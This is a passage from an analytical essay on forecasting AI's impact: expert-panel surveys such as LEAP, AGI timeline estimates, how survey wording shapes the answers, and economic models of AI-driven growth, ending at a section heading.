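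Another approach is to place AI on a scale of social impact. In his book *On the Edge*, the election forecaster Nate Silver proposed a Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions from 1 to 10. Inventions at each level are supposed to be about ten times as powerful as those one level below, and about a tenth as common. Credit cards are a low 7, electricity and the internet are 8s, and fire and agriculture are 9s. An invention ranked 10 begins a new epoch for the planet.

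The scale lets people compare AI with familiar technologies, but they disagree about how to rate those technologies. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. The blogger thezvi, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, thought the blockchain deserved a low 6 at best, and when he asked readers to compare it with other technologies rated 6, it lost heavily. If people can't agree on how to rate a technology that already exists, they will probably disagree about how to rate AI in 2040.

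The top of the scale poses a more serious problem for predictions of takeover. Silver's level 10 includes AI taking control from humans, but also other forms of "technological singularity". thezvi argues that AI smarter than people would be a 10 even if humanity kept control and got the outcomes it hoped for. So a forecaster who gives level 10 a 10% probability might put the chance of losing control anywhere from near zero to almost 10%.

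LEAP used the scale anyway, and told panelists that it would never resolve the question because the answer is "inherently subjective". It couldn't reward accuracy, so it offered prizes for thoughtful written reasons. It asked the question again nine months later, which showed how opinion had changed. The scale works reasonably well for tracking such changes, as long as people interpret the levels the same way each time.

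A later vote by a panel does produce an answer that forecasts can be scored against. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of draft forecasting questions, uses a similar method for the share of US patents that go to designs generated mainly by AI, relying on the best estimate of a "resolution council". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) goes further and proposes testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments on topics that are hard to score objectively, such as long-range scenarios, which could give them feedback long before 2036.

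The panel may be wrong, or its standards may change. People who have used a remarkable tool for five years may no longer find it remarkable. The result could also depend on who is on the panel. LEAP plans to use its own panel in 2030 or recruit one with a similar mix (40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists). The professions have given similar forecasts so far, so the mix may not matter much. I worry more about changing standards, because everyone on the panel could get used to AI at the same time.

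### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In its first survey round, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prizewinning novels, outperform every freelance software engineer and compress years of research into months or less. LEAP then asked respondents to predict what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in a December 2030 survey. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%.

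The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, released on 10 November 2025, reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question differently, as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. Within days, readers pointed out that the text had left out the words "best matching", which matter because a panelist could choose the rapid scenario without thinking that all of it had come true. They then noticed the larger problem that the experts had predicted a share of votes. This is different from a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

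If a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability *p*, expects a share *a* of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't, the average share she expects is

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

LEAP scores single-number estimates by squared error, so her best answer is *s*. The imaginary forecasters below show how far *s* can be from *p*.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (*b*) | Best answer (*s*) |
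|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| Carla | 46% | 50% | 0% | 23% |
| Dev | 23% | 85% | 15% | 31% |

Ana, Ben and Carla should all answer 23%, although Carla thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as Ben does. Dev agrees with Ana about AI but should give a higher answer, because he expects some panelists to misjudge what happened. Ana is the only one whose answer equals the probability she gives to rapid progress. But she is sure that the vote will be unanimous one way or the other, so she has to give a share that she knows will not occur.

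The two numbers can also match if the mistaken votes balance. With *p* at 23% and *a* at 90%, *b* would have to be about 3%, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

The institute's researchers sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a vote there would be nothing to score. The researchers also argued, fairly, that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. They first agreed to restore the "best matching" qualification, and by early December they had corrected the larger error too. The revised text states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. They made the same change in the post announcing the results.

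The correction fixed the description, but it couldn't change the answers of panelists who had misread the question. The scenarios take up more than two pages, and a panelist could easily have forgotten the exact question by the end. At least one superforecaster said that he had misread it. If most of the panel did the same and gave their own probabilities, the original sentence may have been closer to what they meant than the corrected one. Nobody can tell from the data whether they did. LEAP could have avoided the problem by asking each person for their own probability, without scoring it, and then separately for their prediction of the vote.

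Some readers also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A panelist who expected less still had to predict votes among the three options. Other panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. People with very different views of what AI can do now could therefore favor "slow".

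The scenarios also describe only AI's capabilities. LEAP told panelists to ignore whether regulation, social norms or slow integration would keep people from using those capabilities. In the rapid scenario, people still set the high-level vision and leave daily execution to machines. A unanimous vote for "rapid" in 2030 would be strong evidence about AI's abilities, but it wouldn't show that AI had taken over an economy or a government in any of the three senses.

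### Expert statements that nobody can score

Most expert opinion about AI and society is never turned into a forecasting question, even a flawed one. In October and November 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts how life would have changed by 2040. Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, report that 328 people took part and 166 of them wrote answers to the main question. The researchers call the exercise nonscientific because they didn't choose the experts at random. They wanted a broad range of ideas more than a forecast.

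Most of the forecast they got would fail the clairvoyance test. Two of the ideas they highlight are that people's sense of time and space will change and that a new meaning of life will arise in a "self-actualized economy". A clairvoyant would have to ask what either one means. Other statements are clear enough but can hardly turn out false. For example, the suggestion that laws *can* be established to require responsible design of AI tools would be true in 2040 even if no country had passed one. Researchers who try to grade technology forecasts from the 1960s to the 1980s run into the same vagueness.

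The multiple-choice answers have numbers attached but aren't much easier to check. More than half of the experts expected AI's effect on politics and elections to be more negative than positive by 2040. To score that prediction, someone would have to compare the elections of 2040 with those of a world without AI and decide which effects were bad.

Some of the statements could become questions that can be settled, but only by leaving out part of what they claim. Rainie and Anderson list the idea that people will form intimate and meaningful relationships with bots, and that some will give them most of their affection. LEAP later asked what share of US adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day, with a July 2025 poll that put the share at 6% as the baseline. A future poll can settle that question, but it can't show whether the relationships are meaningful, and it would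 count a lonely person who chats with a bot for five minutes each evening the same as one who has stopped seeing friends.

Businesses' forecasts of their own use of AI are much easier to check, because the US Census Bureau repeatedly asks firms both what they expect to do and what they are doing. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the two for 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at close to the expected rate.

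## What expert panels and skilled forecasters expect

Researchers forecast the use of AI across a whole economy by asking many people and comparing their answers, because nobody knows everyone's plans the way a firm knows its own. LEAP has done this about once a month since June 2025.

### How LEAP combines its answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts. The researchers looked for people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as heavily cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second survey. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The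 experts seem to take the work seriously. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

For a quantity such as a share of working hours, each panelist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. A 25th percentile of 9% means the panelist sees a one-in-four chance that the outcome will fall below 9%. "The median expert expects 18%" means that 18% is the middle value among all the panelists' 50th percentiles.

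LEAP reports averages instead of medians when the probabilities of several options have to add up to 100%, because the medians might not. The two can differ a lot. If nine panelists give an outcome a 1% chance and a tenth is certain of it, the median is 1% and the average is almost 11%. An average of 11% could therefore reflect mild concern across the panel or strong conviction among a few panelists.

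### Forecasts for 2030 and 2040

In the 2025 surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1% at the time. The share of adults who use AI for companionship at least daily would rise from 6% to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040.

Even the low end of these ranges implies a lot of change. The median expert gave a 75% chance that AI would assist with at least 9% of work hours in 2030. The public's median forecast was 10%, compared with 18% for the experts.

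These forecasts do not amount to AI running the economy by 2030. If generative AI assisted with 18% of work hours, people would work the other 82% without it and would still take part in the assisted hours. The electricity figure is even less relevant to takeover because it measures how much computing AI does, not who makes decisions.

### The spring 2026 survey

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked again about AI's overall impact by 2040, using Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. Superforecasters gave nearly the same probabilities for levels 8 to 10: 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

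Forecasts had risen slightly since the summer of 2025, after nine months of rapid progress in AI. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, on a scale where each level is meant to represent a tenfold difference in power.

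The 2050 date for AGI comes from the same survey. It is a median that assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Under that assumption, the forecast is a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

To get the plain chance for any of these dates, we have to put the 20 futures without AGI back in:

P(AGI by 2039) ≈ 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

The same multiplication gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does.

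Musk's deadline of 2036 falls before the earliest of these dates. Interpolating in a straight line from spring 2026 to 2039 would give AGI roughly a 15% chance by the end of 2036, or less if the experts expect the yearly chance to grow. The panel therefore treats AGI within ten years as unlikely but possible.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A single median conceals two kinds of doubt. Each expert is unsure what will happen, and the experts also disagree with one another. LEAP's researchers combined the two by, in effect, picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from the range she gave. The spread of the results, measured as variance, splits into two parts:

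total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, another expects 20%, and each has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is 5², or 25. Their central forecasts lie 5 points either side of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance therefore comes from individual uncertainty and half from disagreement. LEAP found nearly the same split across all the questions on which people could express a range, with 49% from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

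A policymaker who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half the variance. The standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, because it is the square root of the variance.

The disagreement is wide on some questions. A quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%. On whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter gave more than 81% and a quarter less than 30%. (Clark's account of AI's part in the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that the first quarter were nearer the mark.)

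LEAP found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry. However, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to overturn LEAP's result, but the small number of people who build the most advanced models may think differently from the rest of industry.

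Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement among experts about when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

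### Surveys of AI researchers

LEAP handpicks its experts, while the research project AI Impacts surveys large numbers of people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which shows how much a forecast date can depend on wording. The researchers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But when asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, they didn't reach a 50% chance until 2116.

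These answers are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts defines the first milestone as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when machines *could be built* to do the same for any occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the definition covers what people could build, not what employers have adopted. Language models wrote most of the first draft of that review, which humans then checked and revised. A likelier explanation is that "every task" makes people think of technology, while "every occupation" makes them think of jobs such as surgeon and priest.

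80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports another odd pair of answers from the survey. The median researcher gave machines a 25% chance of outperforming humans at everything, which would include AI research, by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

A subtler change of wording also affects forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. The two questions should produce the same curve, but Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the dates by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts knows about the problem and, as its *FAQ* explains, keeps all the wordings from year to year, which makes changes over time more trustworthy than any one date.

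Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This preference is separate from their forecasts, since someone could favour a slowdown while thinking AGI is 30 years away.

### Earlier dates from other forecasters

Metaculus users expect general AI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In mid-2023, The Decoder reported a Metaculus estimate of October 2031, down from 2057 a year earlier. A copy of the site from about early 2026, kept by Longterm Wiki, shows an estimate of August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. The estimated date moved back by only ten months in about two and a half years, so the expected wait fell from about eight years to about six and a half.

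The Metaculus definition of AGI is harder to meet than LEAP's in one respect, because it requires robotic skill, such as assembling a car from instructions, and it also requires the system to pass as human under expert questioning. But Metaculus requires only that a single system pass a fixed set of tests, whereas LEAP's AGI must beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Metaculus users don't seem to expect AGI to end ordinary life quickly. They estimated that the human population would be 8.79 billion five years after AGI, somewhat more than today, and gave a 35% chance that a universal basic income would exist by then. The population estimate is weak evidence because only 41 people had answered that question.

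Forecasts also depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI examined a group who had predicted AI progress during 2025, and half of them expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030. Epoch described the group, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work in AI safety and enter AI forecasting contests, so the group's answers don't represent the whole field.

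The most aggressive recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) announced that all of the group's forecasters now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping.

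| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could be built for every occupation | 2116 |
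| Metaculus users | About early 2026 | General AI, including robotic skill | August 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human research team | 2027 |

All of these milestones concern capability, so even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, humans could still be in control.

### The panel beside the public figures

LEAP's report contrasts its experts with the heads of AI companies, who have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The two groups do differ, but most of the well-known predictions have no exact counterpart among the panel's questions. Some of the closest questions come from two other LEAP surveys. The late 2025 survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covers hiring and very small companies. The June and July 2026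 survey, in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers economic growth.

The table also includes a prediction from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, which ends its forecasts for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, although Benaich grades his predictions every year and will have to grade this one.

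| Public claim | Nearest LEAP question | Panel's answer | Is it the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: humans unlikely to be in control in 2036 | AI's impact reaches level 10 by 2040 | 11% | No. Humans may keep control at level 10 |
| Altman: AGI probably by January 2029 | LEAP's AGI | About 20% by 2039 | Partly. LEAP sets its own tests of skill and cost |
| Benaich: "AGI 2027" | LEAP's AGI | About 20% by 2039 | Impossible to tell without a definition |
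| Erdil: about 30% for full automation of remote work by 2035 | LEAP's AGI | Roughly 15% by 2035, by straight line | Close, but employers might not use AGI at once |
| Amodei: growth of 10–15% a year | Growth of at least 10% in advanced economies in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | Same measure, with a date and a condition added |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go by 2030 | Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% in 2025, 7.8% in 2040 | No. Hiring at 15 companies is not employment |
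| Narayanan and Kapoor: transformative effects will take decades | AI's impact reaches level 9 or 10 by 2040 | 35% | Partly. "Transformative" has no agreed level |

The panel's forecast is closest to that of Erdil, the only public figure in the group who gave a number, and the two differ by about a factor of two. That disagreement is substantial, but much smaller than comparing "2035" with "2050" suggests. Other public figures might also turn out to be closer to the panel if they stated probabilities.

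The panel's growth forecasts are closer to the sceptics' view. The median expert expects growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year in advanced economies over the past two decades. Moll and Imas use about the same figure, 4 to 5%, as their baseline for a much earlier date. Converting the panel's conditional forecasts into unconditional ones would require a probability of rapid progress. The 23% figure from 2025 cannot be used for this because it is a forecast of how panelists will vote.

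Hiring is the least informative comparison. The share of recent graduates and other beginners among new hires had already fallen from 15% in 2023 to about 7%, and the experts expect it to stay there. That share would not change if companies hired half as many people at every level, even though many entry-level jobs would disappear.

The economist Tyler Cowen told Altman in an interview that he expected billion-dollar companies run by "two or three people with AIs" in about two and a half years. Altman thought it could happen sooner. LEAP asked experts when at least three companies with no more than five employees would each report a value of $10 billion, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032. A company like the one Cowen described could exist next year without meeting LEAP's criteria, which require three such companies, each worth ten times as much.

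The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June that asked about deaths, damage and authoritarian government. These are different from loss of control, so of all the predictions, Musk's is the one the survey matches least closely. The median expert gives a 5% chance that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period if AI progress is rapid, and a 1% chance if it is slow. Such a catastrophe could result from human misuse while people still fully control the AI. Humans could also lose control without anyone dying, which is roughly the future Musk thinks most likely.

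The panel considers a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Together, these estimates imply about a 31% chance by 2035. An error in a power grid's software would count if it did that much damage, even if engineers fixed it the same week.

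Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the worst outcomes without setting a deadline. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. So although the experts expect later dates, many don't dismiss the extreme warnings.

### Whether the panel is too slow

Part of the gap between the panel and the public figures probably comes from LEAP's strict definition of AGI. The experts gave about a 20% chance to AGI by 2039 but 35% to an impact at level 9 or above by 2040, so at least some of them must think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting that definition. The panel's forecast of AGI in 2050 therefore doesn't mean that it expects no great change before then.

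An early date can also be misleading. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, and the superforecasters gave the earliest median, 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on the survey called them the most bullish group. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of them expected an early AI win because of how the test works, such as its many questions about weather and sport, where access to data matters more than judgment.

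The panel has also underestimated progress on narrow questions with clear answers, so wording cannot fully explain its errors. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, but an error of five years is large. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a result that even the superforecasters had not expected before 2028. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that experts underestimated progress across 18 months of forecasts, and that superforecasters underestimated it even more.

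One possible reason is that experts in the spring 2026 survey seem to have assumed that progress on long software tasks would slow sharply after 2026. At the time of the survey, the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median date for that was 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to the trend. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, close to what the experts had expected by December.

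Assuming a slowdown can be reasonable, since trends do end and the experts may have known of obstacles that extrapolation ignores. They may also have been accounting for the limits of METR's test as well as the progress of the models. If METR ran out of suitable long tasks, it could not report an eight-hour result however good the models became.

Habit probably plays a part in the superforecasters' estimates. They built their records largely on short-range questions about politics, where expecting little change is often a good rule. That rule works badly for a quantity that doubles several times in the forecast period. But habit alone should have made superforecasters slower than the experts to change their estimates of AI's impact, and between 2025 and 2026 they raised them by about twice as much as the experts did.

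The panel gave its AGI dates in April and May 2026, months before the METR estimates that changed minds at the AI Futures Project. Some panelists would presumably give earlier dates today.

It seems reasonable to treat 2050 as somewhat late for the capability that LEAP describes, though we can't tell by how many years from the panel's misses on programming tests. Those misses are a poorer guide to its forecasts of growth, hiring or companionship. A single new model can sharply raise the best score on a test, while the share of adults who talk to AI every day changes only as millions of people change what they do. GPT-5.2, for example, solved five of the 15 programming problems, whereas the best earlier models had each solved one.

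## From AI capability to the economy

A better model changes the economy only after firms start using it, reorganise their work around it, buy the computers and machines it needs, and find customers for the extra output. Laws and physical processes can slow this down. Forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can therefore still disagree widely about how large the economy will be.

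### From a capable model to extra output

The share of firms using AI overstates how far adoption has gone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Most of those firms use it for only a few tasks. The paper estimates AI's reach in mid-2026 at about 14% of all tasks in the economy, a figure it calls conservative. It assumes that people use AI for a tenth of that work, which would mean AI takes part in about 1.4% of all work. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that most large companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and that about a third had begun to expand its use.

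Using AI for one task may not speed up the business around it. Suppose a bank's AI reads a small firm's accounts in two minutes instead of two days. If the credit committee still meets every second Thursday, the customer waits about as long as before. The bank would gain far more if AI could approve small loans on the spot, but the bank would have to rewrite its rules, retrain its officers and satisfy its regulator. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that the economist Alex Imas and his co-authors think the timing of AI's effects may depend on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within a firm.

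AI also needs chips, data centres and electricity, which somebody has to pay for before the revenue arrives. Some delays have little to do with money or intelligence. For example, a medical trial may have to follow patients for five years, and the law may require a doctor's signature on a prescription however good the software is.

The last step is demand, because firms won't increase output unless they expect someone to buy it. Workers are also customers, so if AI replaces a large part of their wages, firms may struggle to sell what AI helps them make. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output invested, and that the shrinking consumer market could deprive AI innovation of its returns. This isn't inevitable, since the owners of AI could spend their gains, or governments could tax them and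 give the money to everyone else.

### How one slow step limits the rest

Suppose each unit of output takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 80 of those hours free. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, people still have to supply the other 20 hours for each unit. The 100 hours of labour that used to produce one unit can now produce five. If *s* is the share of tasks that AI makes free, output can rise at most by a factor of

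1 / (1 − *s*)

Better AI can raise this ceiling only by taking on new tasks, since the tasks it already does cost nothing. The ceiling is 5 when AI does 80% of tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Two people who expect AI to automate "nearly everything" could therefore disagree tenfold about output if one means 90% of tasks and the other means 99%.

Even the fivefold gain requires that people can move to the remaining work. If the accountants whose tasks AI now does can't become nurses or electricians, the remaining tasks have no more workers than before, and output doesn't rise.

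Even a fivefold rise would mean growth of 17.5% a year over ten years, or 5.5% a year over thirty. The ceiling allows a decade of double-digit growth, but not much more unless AI keeps taking on new tasks.

Real economies are also more flexible than the example. Economists measure the flexibility with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as people find it easier to use more of one task's output in place of another's. For σ below 1, the ceiling becomes

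(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5, which would raise the ceiling in the 80% example from 5 to 25. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. They note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it, so it remains unclear how limiting the slow tasks are.

History gives some support to the idea that bottlenecks limit growth fairly tightly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) describes automation as a process at least 200 years old, running from the spinning jenny to computer chips. Yet Jones (2026) points out in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, that US income per person has grown by a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years. He compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In his view, weak links will slow AI's effects without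 preventing them, and growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all of them. The timescale he has in mind is decades. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which first contacted him after he had finished the article.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research both issued the study as a working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, which may be why only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. Only two of the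 economists came from the group invited for being well known. The sample was also younger and more European than the full list, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

Respondents first forecast the US economy without any assumption about AI, then again under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, similar to LEAP's. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that an expert panel would pick this scenario as the best match for 2030. They gave 47% to moderate progress and 39% to slow progress.

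| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% in early 2026. A fall to 55% would be large, but ageing would cause part of it. The economists expected 59.2% even if AI progress was slow, so AI would account for about four of the seven points, or roughly 10 million people. They forecast unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so they expected most of these people to leave the workforce rather than look for jobs.

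Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that economic growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert gave 9.3%. When asked why such capable AI would not raise growth more, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

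Growth rates look closer together than they are. Doubling times make the gap with the company leaders easier to see.

| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 29 years | US average, 2021–2025 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | Economists, if AI progress is rapid |
| 5.3% | 13 years | AI experts, if AI progress is rapid |
| 10% | 7.3 years | Bottom of Amodei's range |
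| 15% | 5 years | Top of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Aschenbrenner |

After 20 years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year would be twice as large. At 10% it would be almost seven times as large, and at 15% more than sixteen times.

The survey suggests that the two sides, at least among economists, disagree less about how good AI will get than about how much a given level of AI progress would affect growth. Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of it, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16.1%. Most of the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. In February 2026, LEAP's panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than these respondents had, yet its economic forecasts were about the same. Better models alone may therefore not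 bring the two sides to agree.

The study could understate the effect of extreme progress. "Rapid" ranges from AI that barely meets the description to AI that improves itself every week, and respondents may have pictured the milder end. The researchers also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which may have led respondents to give answers closer to past values.

### The case against double-digit growth

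Moll and Imas recommend starting instead by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has predicted growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Few people who casually predict double-digit growth seem to have increases that large in mind.

They accept that it is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, each extra machine adds less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. If machines can replace the workers, this limit weakens or disappears, and the economy can grow as fast as it builds machines. An ordinary undergraduate model with a few plausible-looking numbers will produce an explosion. Their objection is that such models take five conditions for granted:

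1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People continue to spend heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself advances explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose the automated half of the economy grows by 30% a year and the other half by 1%, so the whole economy grows by 15.5%. As automated goods become cheap, people may spend the savings on things AI can't supply, such as land near a city or a human carer. If automated goods fall to a tenth of total spending, the whole economy grows by only 3.9%, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

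If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of all five being met would be only 33%. Moll and Imas give no such probabilities and say they aren't making a forecast.

Moll's bet against 15% growth in any year through 2033 gives a better idea of how far apart the sides are. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the fast-growth side, three people including the philosopher William MacAskill. The terms measure growth from the previous peak in output per person, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. At these odds the fast-growth side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning, so its members can think an explosion unlikely and still like the bet. (They may want somewhat better odds, because $240,000 would matter less to them in an economy that was exploding.)

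### The reply from those who expect an explosion

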